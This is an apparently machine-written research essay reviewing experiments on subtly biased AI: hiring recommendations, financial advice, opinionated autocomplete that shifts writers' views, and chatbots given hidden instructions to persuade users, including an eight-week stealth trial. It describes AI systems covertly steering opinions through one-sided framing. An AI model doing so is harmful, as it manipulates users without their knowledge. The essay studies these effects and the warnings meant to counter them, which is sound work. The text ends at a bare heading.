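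*Warning people about the risk of AI error*, a 2026 follow-up, notes that they did this even though the task had clear visual criteria, people could do it well unaided, and the AI's errors were noticeable. The follow-up found that a warning about such errors reduced the bias people acquired. It also describes a case study of clinicians who repeatedly saw an AI's predictions and unintentionally changed how they made decisions, apparently because they had worked out what the AI was looking for. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports that repeated use of biased AI made people more biased in a range of tasks, including one with a widely used image generator.

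If the same happened in hiring, counting only the shortlists people made with the AI's help could understate the harm, because a recruiter might carry the AI's preferences into interviews or to another firm. Nobody has shown this for race in hiring, and the errors in the medical task had nothing to do with social groups. Wilson and colleagues' participants always did the round without AI first, so a simple follow-up would be to add another round without AI at the end and see whether their choices became even again.

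### Advice to spend less

In the hiring and medical experiments, the researchers chose the bias. Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026), in *What Would Jeeves Do?*, studied what happened when people asked an AI assistant about their own money. In July 2026 they randomly divided about 4,000 Americans into four groups. One group learned the recent inflation rate, another talked to the assistant for up to five minutes about inflation and what it meant for their spending and saving, a third did both, and the fourth did neither.

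People mostly asked about their household budgets, and the assistant generally advised them to cut back. This changed how their expectations about inflation affected their spending, both planned and actual. In simplified form, the relationship is:

spending = *a* + *b* × expected inflation + *c* × chat + *d* × (expected inflation × chat)

Here *chat* is 1 for people who talked to the assistant and 0 for everyone else. The *pass-through* is how much spending changes when expected inflation rises by one point. It is *b* without the assistant and *b* + *d* with it. Suppose people buy things sooner when they expect higher prices, and each extra point of expected inflation adds $20 to monthly spending among those who didn't talk to the assistant but only $5 among those who did. Then *b* is 20 and *d* is −15 (all figures are invented). Giving the inflation figure to a random half of the sample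 shifts expectations independently of people's circumstances, so we can separate the effect of a belief from the effect of being, say, poor and worried.

The conversations did little to change people's uncertainty, their explanations for inflation or their grasp of economic concepts. Gorodnichenko and Heil suggest that households may know what is coming but not what to do about it, and that advice fills this gap. Advice can therefore change what people do while hardly changing what they believe about the world, and a study that measured only beliefs would have missed most of the effect.

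The assistant's advice clearly leaned towards spending less, when it could have suggested buying a car before prices rose or moving savings to a better account. But this asymmetry may have helped people. A human adviser would probably also tell someone who asks how to make a budget stretch to spend less. We would need to know how much these households should have spent to call the lean harmful.

Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) attempt to set such a standard in *AI Financial Advice*. They had a representative sample of adults write prompts asking for advice on spending and investing, then simulated what would happen to people who followed the answers for life. Following GPT-5.2's advice would bring most people closer to *life cycle theory*, the standard economic account of how to spread spending and saving over a lifetime, in particular by building up larger savings buffers. By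 that standard, advice to cut back is often right. It could still be wrong for someone who already saves too much, or for the economy if millions of households follow it in the same month.

The same study found a difference that is easier to call a bias. GPT-5.2 advised women to put a smaller proportion of their money into shares than it advised men to. Two-thirds of the difference arose because women and men wrote different prompts, and the remaining third came from the gender label itself. Suppose the whole difference were 6 percentage points (an invented figure), of which the label accounted for 2, and shares returned 4 points a year more than the alternative. The label would then reduce a woman's return by 0.08 percentage points a year, leaving a lump sum a little over 2 per cent smaller after 30 years. No user would notice this in a single answer. The different prompts may matter more,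 since Blumberg (2026), an article from Stanford's business school, reports that prompts written by women led to advice that would build less wealth.

The simulation assumes that people follow the advice they are given. Choukhmane and colleagues, who found a gap between groups, did not measure behaviour. Gorodnichenko and Heil did, but they did not test for a gap. An experiment could do both by giving otherwise identical men and women the advice the model writes for each, then tracking what they do with their savings.

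Investors do seem to act on AI advice with real money. Baldinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, used trading records from a wealth management platform that had introduced an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini. She compared portfolio changes among investors who had started using the assistant with changes among those who had not yet started. Users shifted 7.6 percentage points towards index funds and away from individual shares, and the expected return they lost through poor diversification fell by 0.43 percentage points on average. Investors chose when to start, so some may already have decided to diversify. If the assistant did cause these changes, its advice made investors better off, so evidence that people follow an assistant does not by itself show that it harms them.

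### From a large bias to a subtle one

None of the experiments on how people use an AI's advice tested a subtle bias. The medical AI made noticeable errors, the budgeting assistant gave most people broadly the same advice, and Wilson and colleagues' more mildly biased AI favoured one group by about three to one. The models that scored Chilean applicants barely distinguished between elite and common surnames.

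Wilson and colleagues tested two strengths of bias, so their table allows a rough estimate of how people's response changes with the strength of the bias. In the milder rounds, the AI's recommendations were on average 25 points away from an even split, and people's shortlists moved 24 points from where they were with the even-handed AI. In the extreme rounds, the recommendations were 50 points away and the shortlists moved 38. The shortlists therefore reflected nearly all of the milder bias and about three-quarters of the extreme bias. The estimates for individual rounds are noisy, but they show no sign that people's response shrinks faster than the bias.

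Even a very small bias of this kind should affect reviewers' decisions in proportion to its size, because reviewers see individual recommendations, and a slight overall bias doesn't make any one of them less persuasive. Suppose an AI gives White candidates 52 per cent of its recommendations. If reviewers follow it as they followed the milder AI, White candidates will have about a 76 per cent chance of an interview and non-White candidates about 74 per cent. No reviewer could detect such a bias from a few shortlists. Wilson and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people relied less on recommendations once they noticed the bias, so a larger share of a subtle bias than of a blatant one may carry over into decisions.

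When each answer is only slightly slanted, the effect depends partly on how the advice is presented. A reviewer who sees scores of 73.0 and 73.4 may reasonably treat the two applicants as equal, in which case the bias doesn't affect the decision. If the software shows only a ranked list, the same 0.4 points put one applicant above the other, and the reviewer can't see how small the difference is. Advice in words has no such ranking to magnify a slight bias. A faint suggestion to economise might change nobody's spending or change everybody's a little, and we can't tell which from the trial because it tested only one kind of assistant. As an AI's bias gets smaller, the bias people inherit from it probably shrinks faster, because people can learn an AI's errors only if the errors are regular enough to form a pattern.

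Testing a subtle bias directly would take a very large experiment. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in majority-White shortlists from 50 to 52 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each of the two groups would need about

2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.02² = 9,800 shortlists

The two groups together would need nearly 13 times as many shortlists as Wilson and colleagues had. It is much easier to measure the model's bias on thousands of résumés, separately measure how far reviewers follow its recommendations (the pass-through), and multiply the two. A 2-point bias and a pass-through of 0.9 would give 1.8 points. The pass-through is the weak part of that estimate, because it so far comes from people who had four minutes to choose between equally good candidates and did not have to justify their choices to anyone. A recruitment platform could measure it properly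 by randomly varying which of two equally matched candidates its software recommends and recording whom the recruiters invite.

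## Writing assistants with a slant

People who use a writing assistant usually aren't asking for advice, but the assistant may still influence what they think. Many email programs and word processors now offer *autocomplete*, in which a language model suggests how the text could continue when the writer pauses, and the writer can accept the suggestion with one key. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) tested whether suggestions that consistently favour one side of an argument change the writer's mind. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) extended the experiment to more topics and tested whether warnings could protect people.

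### A post about social media

In the 2023 experiment, 1,506 Americans wrote at least five sentences about whether social media is good for society, on a page that looked like a Reddit discussion. About a third wrote alone. The others got suggestions from GPT-3, which had hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

People who wrote with the positive assistant were about twice as likely as people writing alone to argue that social media is good. The negative assistant had an equally large effect in the other direction. Copying explains only part of this, since people wrote 63 per cent of their sentences without accepting any suggested words.

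In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of people who had used the positive assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who had written alone. The effect on attitudes was *d* = 0.22 for the positive assistant and 0.19 for the negative one. The effect on the posts was about 0.5, so people's opinions moved much less than their writing did.

The control group wrote without an assistant, so the experiment doesn't directly compare a slanted assistant with a balanced one. But the two assistants moved people in opposite directions, which the presence of an assistant alone can't explain. A bigger weakness is that Jakesch and colleagues didn't ask for people's opinions before the task, because they worried that people would feel committed to their answers. They could compare group averages but couldn't see who had changed their mind.

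Few people noticed the slant. Ten per cent of those who already agreed with the assistant called its suggestions unbalanced, compared with 30 per cent of those who disagreed with it.

### More topics, and opinions from weeks before

The two newer experiments involved 2,582 people. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, describes how they worked, and a Cornell press release, *AI assistants can sway writers' attitudes, even when they're watching for bias* (2026), gives the direction of each slant:

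| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,485 | 1,097 |
| Model | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Topics | standardised testing in education | death penalty, genetically modified organisms, voting by felons, fracking |
| Slant | in favour of testing | liberal on the first two topics, conservative on the others |
| Compared with | no assistant; a list of the AI's arguments | no assistant; a warning before writing; an explanation afterwards |
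| When people gave their opinion | after writing | weeks before writing, and after |

Someone writing about the death penalty might type "In my view" and see a suggestion that it should be illegal because the American constitution forbids cruel and unusual punishment.

In the first experiment, people who wrote with the slanted assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position, on a scale from 1 to 5, than people who wrote alone. If everyone had started at 3 ("not sure"), this would be like almost half of them moving to 4. Unrelated questions in the survey helped to hide its purpose, which makes it less likely that people were giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

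The second experiment is stronger evidence that people changed their minds, because the researchers could compare each person's answer with one from weeks earlier. People who had the assistant moved towards its position, while the views of those without it did not change. The effect also was not limited to one political direction.

About three-quarters of people who got the assistant's suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Most also denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking.

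### Do people come to believe what they write?

Psychologists knew before these experiments that changing what people write can change what they think. Williams-Ceci gave Dolan three possible reasons. People may notice that their essay and their opinion don't match, and adjust the opinion (*cognitive dissonance*). They may infer their opinion from what they have written, as an observer would (*self-perception*). Or one side's arguments may be fresher in their memory when they take the survey (*biased scanning*). If the last explanation is right, the effect might fade as soon as other arguments come to mind, and a survey taken minutes after the essay would be too early to show this.

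The list of arguments tested whether information alone explains the effect. The attitudes of people who read the list before writing shifted less than those of people who got the suggestions as they wrote. According to the preprint's abstract, the assistant works partly by getting people to put biased views into their own writing. The published abstract, which appears in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*, makes the weaker claim that easier access to the biased information doesn't fully explain the influence.

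The weaker claim is better supported, because the list and the autocomplete suggestions differed in several ways. People saw the list once and could skim it, whereas the suggestions kept appearing and each continued the sentence the person was writing. A cleaner test would show another group the same kind of suggestions at the same moments but not let them insert the words.

About 30 per cent of people in the first experiment accepted no suggested words. Dolan and Science News both report that these people's attitudes shifted too, which would count against the idea that people adopt opinions they have copied into their essays. But Williams-Ceci said that attitudes shifted "even including" these people, which could just mean that the average counts them. If they hadn't moved at all and everyone else had moved by 0.64 points, the average would still be 0.7 × 0.64, or about 0.45. An average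 shift of nearly half a point therefore doesn't show that these people changed their minds.

Assistants could still plausibly influence writers by steering which topics they write about. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people about replays of their writing sessions and analysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. Writers who saw at least one suggestion on a topic, such as addiction or loneliness, had 1.65 times the odds of writing about that topic in their own words. One interviewee had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but wrote about fake news and harassment instead, because the suggestions "weren't wrong". Another argued against the suggestions, so they still determined what that person wrote about.

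The figure of 1.65 probably overstates the influence, because autocomplete continues whatever the writer has begun. Someone who starts a sentence about loneliness will get suggestions about loneliness. Comparing the randomly assigned assistants avoids this problem and still shows an effect. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction and bullying, while people with the positive one wrote more about global connections.

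### Why the warnings failed

Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that neither warning people about the bias before they wrote nor explaining it afterwards reduced the shift. They had expected people who knew about the bias to resist it, as often happens with misinformation.

The interviews suggest a reason. People checked whether they agreed with each suggestion and felt in control because they could always reject it. But a one-sided assistant can mislead by leaving out the other side, even if its user agrees with every statement it makes, so when a warning prompts people to look for something wrong in the suggestions, they may find nothing.

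The result is better evidence that warnings don't remove the effect than that they don't weaken it. If the 1,097 people were split evenly into four groups, comparing two groups of about 274 on their final answers alone would reliably detect only differences of about 0.24 standard deviations or more. If the whole effect were about 0.2, as in 2023, that comparison could miss a warning that halved it. Accounting for people's earlier opinions makes the comparison more precise, but perhaps not enough to rule out a modest benefit.

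Warnings about chatbots may work better. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an effect in its title, but the warning in that study was about bias towards the user's political opponents.

### How slanted are ordinary assistants?

These experiments used assistants instructed to favour one side. Jakesch and colleagues chose a strong slant to find out what such an assistant could do. When they had people label the assistant's complete suggested sentences, 86 per cent supported the intended side and 8 per cent were balanced.

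With a single hidden prompt setting its slant, GPT-3's suggestions began to match the views of writers who argued strongly for the other side, so the researchers inserted a second instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. An autocomplete without such instructions may therefore mostly follow writers who have already taken a side, and its default slant would matter more for people who haven't made up their minds.

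Audits of default slant in writing have mostly tested longer texts. *IssueBench* (2025) combined 212 political issues, each framed in three ways, with 3,916 templates from real requests for writing help to make 2,490,576 prompts. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) translated 77 of these templates into Swedish and applied them to 107 proposals relevant to Sweden's 2026 election.

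The six models differed a lot. When the prompt didn't ask for a particular side, most of ChatGPT's texts were neutral on 77 of the 107 proposals, while most of Grok's argued only in favour on 50. No model mostly argued against any proposal. This may be partly because of the prompts. The paper's example of a neutral prompt asks for an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which sounds like a request for arguments in favour. All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, but the differences between parties were not statistically significant.

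This looks much weaker than the instructed slant, but it is an average, and some leanings are strong. On a scale from −2 (against) to 2 (in favour), Grok scored 1.92 on repealing Sweden's gender recognition law, while the other models averaged 0.79. Every model got the same prompts, so their wording can't explain the gap. Gemini 2.5 Flash classified the texts, and the researchers hadn't finished checking its labels against human ones. On a few issues, an ordinary assistant may be about as one-sided as the experimental ones.

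It also matters whether users say which side they want to argue, because the models mostly comply. They did so at least 97 per cent of the time on average when the prompt asked for a text against a proposal, and 83 to 93 per cent of the time when it asked for one in favour.

That help can also distort how readers see the writer. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), British adults wrote paragraphs about political proposals and then edited an AI's version until it reflected their opinion. Nobody told the models to favour a side. Writers changed the AI's paragraph only 23 per cent of the time, and readers rated the writers' views as 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale when the paragraphs were AI-assisted. Telling writers about such distortions didn't make them edit more.

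The five studies focused on how readers saw and responded to the writing, so we can't tell whether the writers' own views moved. If people come to believe what they write, supporters of a proposal should become more supportive and opponents more opposed. The two changes could cancel out in the average, and an experiment like the one on social media would then find no effect.

### Testing an assistant nobody has instructed

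No published co-writing experiment seems to have measured people's attitudes after they used an assistant with only its default slant. In the closest test, which used conversation, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, randomly assigned American voters to discuss a policy issue with a model. Models instructed to argue for one side moved attitudes by more than 10 percentage points compared with uninstructed models. Uninstructed models had no detectable effect, and the uncertainty range excluded the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter.

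This is good evidence against assuming that default slant has the same effect in a weaker form. But it isn't conclusive for writing assistants, because people using autocomplete may put the model's arguments into an essay under their own name, rather than just reading them as they would in a conversation.

A direct test could randomly assign people to one of two ordinary assistants and have them write about an issue on which the two score far apart in audits. On introducing a third legal gender in Sweden, for example, Grok scored −0.46 and the other models averaged 0.83. Issues on which the two agree would serve as a check, because any difference in attitudes there would have to come from something else, such as one assistant writing better. A third group with an instructed assistant would show whether the experiment could detect an effect at all.

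The researchers would also need to score the autocomplete suggestions themselves, since an audit of essays may not predict them. Suppose 60 per cent of an assistant's suggestions favour one side and 40 per cent the other, a gap of 20 points. The gap for the 2023 assistant was at least 80. If attitudes respond in proportion, the effect would fall from a *d* of about 0.2 to about 0.05. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, each group would need

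*n* = 2 × (1 − *r*²) × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*²

people, where *r* is the correlation between people's opinions before and after the experiment. Without the earlier opinions, *n* is about 6,300. With them, and an *r* of 0.8, it falls to about 2,300. The 2023 experiment had about 500 people in each group.

The test should also last longer than one essay. Jakesch and colleagues point out that real users meet the same assistant repeatedly, so the effect of a weak slant might add up. The effect might also fade between uses, or people might stop reading the suggestions. Most emails aren't about politics, so exposure could be low even among people who use autocomplete every day. Mor Naaman, the senior researcher on the 2026 experiments, told Science News that 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could be enough to flip an election. For an ordinary assistant to do that, the changes in attitude would have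 to last until polling day, affect how people vote and mostly favour the same candidate. To measure whether the changes last, researchers could let people use their assigned assistant for several months, then ask for their opinions again some weeks after removing it.

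## Chatbots with a hidden slant, in one conversation and over eight weeks

Unlike people using autocomplete, people who use a chatbot read its arguments as someone else's and can answer back. Most experiments on slanted chatbots have covered one conversation of a few minutes. The exception is a November 2026 trial in which people used a chatbot with a hidden slant for eight weeks. Those eight weeks changed their views far less than a single conversation with an openly persuasive chatbot did.

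### The same facts, framed differently

Fisher and colleagues (2025) had people talk with partisan chatbots, then measured their policy opinions and how they allocated a budget. Both moved towards the chatbot's side, even among people who supported the other party, according to Wise, Zhou and colleagues' (2025) summary in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*. Knowing more about AI protected people only weakly, and recognising the bias did little. The chatbots seem to have influenced people by framing an issue differently, for example as a matter of security or fairness, rather than by using special persuasive techniques.

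Wise and colleagues tested whether framing alone can shift people's opinions. They had three versions of GPT-4 Turbo discuss American defence spending. All three gave the same accurate facts, but one framed them in favour of lower spending, one in favour of higher spending and one neutrally. The first, for example, stressed what the money could do for schools and healthcare. People rated their preference from 1 (substantially decrease spending) to 8 (substantially increase it) before and after exchanging at least six messages with one of the chatbots. Afterwards, people who had talked to either of the slanted chatbots favoured its side more than the neutral group did.

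A fact-checker would not have flagged any of the three chatbots. An auditor could find the slant only by comparing answers to the same question, as Anthropic does with its paired prompts.

The experiment was small, and the analysis left out 178 of the 514 people recruited. Some had connection problems, but others stopped before the sixth exchange or didn't finish the survey. If people who disliked a chatbot's slant were more likely to give up early, the slant would look more persuasive than it was.

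Wise and colleagues also report a backfire effect, which seems to conflict with Fisher and colleagues' result. A third of conservatives hardened their position after talking to the "decrease" chatbot, as did over half of liberals after talking to the "increase" one. But some people would probably have hardened their position after six exchanges with any chatbot, so we can't tell from these shares how many did so because of the slant.

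### Chatbots with no instruction to persuade

Researchers instructed the chatbots in both experiments to be slanted. *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), by Potter, Lai and colleagues, was an early test of default slant, in which voters talked with models that had not been told to persuade them. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) cite it as one reason for concern about AI's influence on how people see candidates. But accurate information can also change how someone votes, so a change of mind after such a conversation isn't necessarily due to slant.

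*The AI's Poker Face* (2026) compared GPT-4o's default slant with instructed slant in spoken conversations about feminism. The model was told to argue to one group that feminism had gone too far and to another that it had not gone far enough. It had no assigned position with a third group, and a fourth group recorded their own views without talking to a model. With no assigned position, GPT-4o still shifted people's opinions, but by less than when it was told to argue for the side they moved toward.

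Aldahoul and colleagues found no such shift from uninstructed models on policy issues. I would give their result more weight on those issues because it amounts to passing an equivalence test on held-out data. Both studies may be right, since a model can have a noticeable slant on feminism and almost none on tax. An average over many issues would then hide the few on which an ordinary chatbot does influence people.

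### How far an open argument can move people

Studies of open persuasion give a rough ceiling for hidden slant, because a chatbot that has to hide its aim can't argue as hard. The largest effects come from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). People in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The AI raised agreement by about 12.9 points compared with a non-political chat. Ordinary people raised it by 4.7 points, and elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 8.3.

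The AI's advantage came mostly from how much information it could supply. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and about 51 words per reply, it lost 4.2 points and did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

*Just the Facts* (2026), a study of people who believed conspiracy theories, also suggests that information accounts for most of the persuasive effect. An AI that gave people relevant facts and counterarguments, but was not instructed to persuade them, reduced their belief by 11.6 points on average. This reduction was not detectably smaller than the one produced by an AI that was trying to persuade them. Only forbidding the AI to use evidence or reasoned counterarguments clearly weakened the effect. Telling the AI to be brief didn't. That seems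 to contradict Hackenburg and colleagues, but the "brief" AI still wrote 588 words per conversation, compared with only about 330 for the restricted AI in the debating study.

These results suggest that a chatbot can change minds without sounding like a campaigner, so a hidden slant, such as a one-sided choice of facts, could be enough. But they also suggest that a slanted aside in an answer about something else should have much less effect than a long argument, because it has room for only one or two facts.

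The ceiling isn't strict, because people may be less wary when they don't know someone is trying to persuade them. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which works by deceiving them. A chatbot that hides its aim is closer to manipulating people than persuading them, even if everything it tells them is true.

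### Eight weeks of quiet disagreement

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used the same kind of chatbot without that instruction. The third did too, but then had one openly persuasive conversation.

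Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 percentage points.

The third group makes the small number for the hidden campaign much more informative. The open conversation measurably changed people's views on this policy, so those views were not too firm to change and the survey was not too crude to detect a change.

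The estimate of 0.034 is close to zero, but it is also fairly precise. If the groups were equally large, with about 1,050 people each, and people's opinions before and after correlated at 0.8, the uncertainty range would run from about −0.02 to 0.09. The hidden campaign may have had no effect or more than twice the estimated effect, but even the top of this range is only a quarter of the open conversation's effect.

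Timing may explain some of the gap. The open conversation came after the eight weeks of ordinary use, so its effect probably had little time to fade before the final survey, while much of the hidden persuasion could have happened weeks earlier. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of a persuasive conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. If 40 per cent of the 0.36 remained, the effect of the open conversation would be about 0.14, still four times that of the hidden campaign.

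### Rare exposure or weak effect?

A message can fail because people never encounter it or because they encounter it and aren't convinced. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, call these steps "receive" and "accept", following the political scientist John Zaller. For the eight-week trial, we can write:

average effect = share of people with whom the topic arose × average effect on those people

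The hidden chatbot behaved normally with everyone else, so their average effect should be zero. Very different combinations give the same result of 0.034:

| Share of people with whom the topic arose | Effect on those people (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.034 |
| 50% | 0.068 |
| 25% | 0.136 |
| 10% | 0.34 |

In the first row, hidden persuasion reaches everyone but has little effect. In the last, it works about as well as an open argument but reaches only one person in ten. We can't tell from the average effect alone which row is closest to the truth.

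Exposure may have been low. Huxiu's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a news feature in *Science*, mentions a case in which only 73 of 8,000 people (under 1 per cent) were willing to discuss politics with an AI. But someone who asks a chatbot about rent, a tax return or the price of a car could easily touch on economic policy without meaning to discuss politics.

Weak effects are also plausible, because the chatbot had to wait for the topic to come up and then argue without revealing its slant. It could therefore present few facts, whereas open persuasion works by presenting many.

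Researchers could use the chat logs to separate the two explanations. The slanted chatbot and the unmodified one behave the same way until someone first raises the policy, so about the same share of people should raise it in both groups. Comparing only those people would show how strongly the hidden arguments affected the people who received them. Researchers would have to select people by their first mention of the policy, because after that the slanted chatbot might prolong the discussion or discourage people from returning to it.

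If people rarely saw the hidden arguments, the effect should grow as they ask chatbots about politics more often, and it may already be large for the few who do so every day. If they saw many of these arguments and ignored them, heavier use would add little.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. That is a good argument under either explanation, as long as the chatbot waits for users to raise a topic. The trial didn't test a chatbot that raises the topic itself, as a company that wanted to influence people could have it do.

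### Would a longer trial have found more?

Eight weeks is long for an experiment, but people may use the same chatbot for years. The small effects of a weak slant could add up over that time if each one fades slowly enough.

Suppose the topic comes up once a week for everyone, each mention shifts attitudes by *e*, and a share *w* of the effect survives each following week. Immediately after the *n*th mention, the total is:

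total = *e* × (1 − *w*^*n*) ÷ (1 − *w*)

If 40 per cent of an effect survives a month and it fades at a steady rate, *w* is about 0.81 and the total after eight weeks is about 4.3*e*. For that total to be 0.034, each mention must shift attitudes by about 0.008 standard deviations. On these assumptions, the total would never rise above about 5.3*e*, or 0.04, however long people used the chatbot, so most of the effect of hidden persuasion would appear within the first eight weeks.

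But effects may not fade steadily. Perhaps 60 per cent of each effect disappears within a week and the rest lasts for good. That would also leave 40 per cent after a month, and a shift of 0.009 per mention would also add up to 0.034 after eight weeks. But after a year of weekly mentions, the total would be about 0.19, more than half the effect of the open conversation.

| How each effect fades | After eight weeks | After a year |
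|---|---|---|
| steadily | 0.034 | 0.04 |
| 60% within a week, the rest never | 0.034 | 0.19 |

The figures are only illustrative, since nobody knows whether the effect of a passing remark fades at the same rate as that of a long argument. But they show why one follow-up survey can't settle the question. Surveying the same people's opinions one, three and six months after the hidden persuasion stopped would show whether its effect levels off above zero.

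### What the trial implies for ordinary chatbots

Taken at face value, the result is reassuring about subtle slant. The researchers had a chatbot pursue a deliberate aim for two months and got a shift of about one point, and most default slant is presumably weaker and less consistent. The result also fits earlier doubts about AI persuasion in general. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, thought that the advantage probably didn't extend to the outside world. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argued about a week before the trial appeared that there was no evidence of AI persuasion working outside studies. The eight-week trial adds a direct test, with random assignment and a comparison group, whereas the earlier absence of evidence could have meant that nobody had looked properly.

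The trial covered only one policy, and people may care or know less about other issues. Participants also used a chatbot built for the study, and may have taken their most important questions to the chatbot they normally use.

A one-point shift may also matter in politics. Aldahoul and colleagues cite research estimating that campaign advertisements shifted vote choice by 0.7 points, an effect not statistically distinguishable from zero, yet campaigns still spend heavily on them. The two numbers aren't equivalent, because policy opinions are easier to shift than votes, but a hidden chatbot campaign could look cheap compared with a television one.

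The direction of the slant also matters. The chatbot in the trial argued against whatever each person already believed. If a country were evenly split on the policy and everyone used such a chatbot, supporters and opponents would move towards each other, and overall support would stay about the same. A default slant pushes everyone the same way. It would probably persuade fewer people, because many already agree with it, but it would shift public opinion overall.

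Both ordinary groups in the trial used unmodified chatbots, which may have had a default slant. The 0.034 is therefore the effect of adding a hidden instruction to a normal chatbot, not the effect of using a normal chatbot instead of none. A trial of default slant would need people to use two ordinary models that lean in different directions on the same issue.

### Why warnings work in conversation

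Warnings did not protect people who wrote with a slanted autocomplete, but they have worked in several studies of chatbots. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, studied 2,144 Americans who held a belief that most economists reject, such as that rent control is beneficial. ChatGPT tried to talk them out of it in three rounds of conversation. Some people first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data was skewed towards sources favouring the party they opposed. A stronger version of the warning added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

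People who got no message moved 1.20 points away from their belief, on a scale from 0 to 4. The lighter message reduced this shift by 23 per cent, to 0.93, and the stronger one reduced it by 28 per cent, to 0.86. A fourth group read that models can have biases and that AI companies try to correct them. This vaguer message reduced the shift significantly less than the two about the opposing party.

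Orchinik and Rand warned people, without mentioning a party, that language models can be prompted to persuade or manipulate and may present information selectively. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans in total, people then discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1 or one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The warnings cut the change in people's attitudes by about 48 per cent, with an uncertainty range from 37 to 60. Also telling people which side the model would argue for made no significant difference.

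The true percentage reduction in persuasion could be even larger, because the measured change includes some drift that a warning can't prevent. The models mostly argued against people's starting positions, and people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time anyway. In absolute terms, though, the benefit was modest, about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

People seem to resist a chatbot mainly by arguing with it. In the experiments in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), a language model wrote all the messages, but some people thought they were talking to another person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people thought an AI's position was fixed, so they saw little point in trying to change it. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's transcripts, by contrast, people who had read the stronger message wrote more and argued more.

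This may explain much of the difference from autocomplete. A warned user can argue with a chatbot, but a warned writer can only judge whether each autocomplete suggestion seems reasonable, and the writers mostly thought the suggestions were reasonable.

The difference may also be smaller than it looks, because the chatbots had a much larger effect to begin with. ChatGPT moved DiGiuseppe and Robison's control group by 0.84 standard deviations, so a 28 per cent reduction is about 0.23. If autocomplete moves people by only 0.2, the same percentage reduction would be less than 0.06, which an experiment with fewer than 300 people in each group would almost certainly fail to detect. Warnings might therefore reduce the effect by the same percentage in both settings.

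Warnings don't work in every conversation. In *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect on conspiracy beliefs. Orchinik and Rand had cautioned that warnings might work differently for factual beliefs than for political questions, where both sides usually have decent arguments. One possible reason is that people on guard against false claims have little to object to if they find only true ones. DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants also held views that most economists think the evidence contradicts, but their warning gave them a party loyalty to defend.

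In that experiment, the stronger message also made people less likely to give up a mistaken belief completely: 22.1 per cent of those who read it did so, compared with 34.4 per cent of those who saw no message. It also made people slightly less trusting of chatbots in general and less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions again. Orchinik and Rand found no significant loss of trust, perhaps because their warning didn't portray the AI as a political enemy.

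Fisher and colleagues found that recognising the bias hardly helped, which is compatible with these results. People who notice a slant without prompting differ from those who don't, for example in how strongly they disagree with it, so comparing the two groups doesn't isolate the effect of noticing. The warning studies are better evidence because they assigned warnings at random.

All of these warnings came just before a conversation about the issue on which the chatbot would try to persuade people. A warning against a hidden slant would have to work weeks later, when the topic comes up in the middle of something else. Testing that directly would be very difficult. If a warning halved the effect in the eight-week trial from 0.034 to 0.017, detecting the difference would take about 19,500 people in each group, even with a correlation of 0.8 between their opinions before and after. It would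 be much easier to warn half of the people who talk to a chatbot like Wise and colleagues' "increase" version, and see whether the warning still helps when the facts are accurate and only the framing is slanted.

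## How to validate a covert-bias metric

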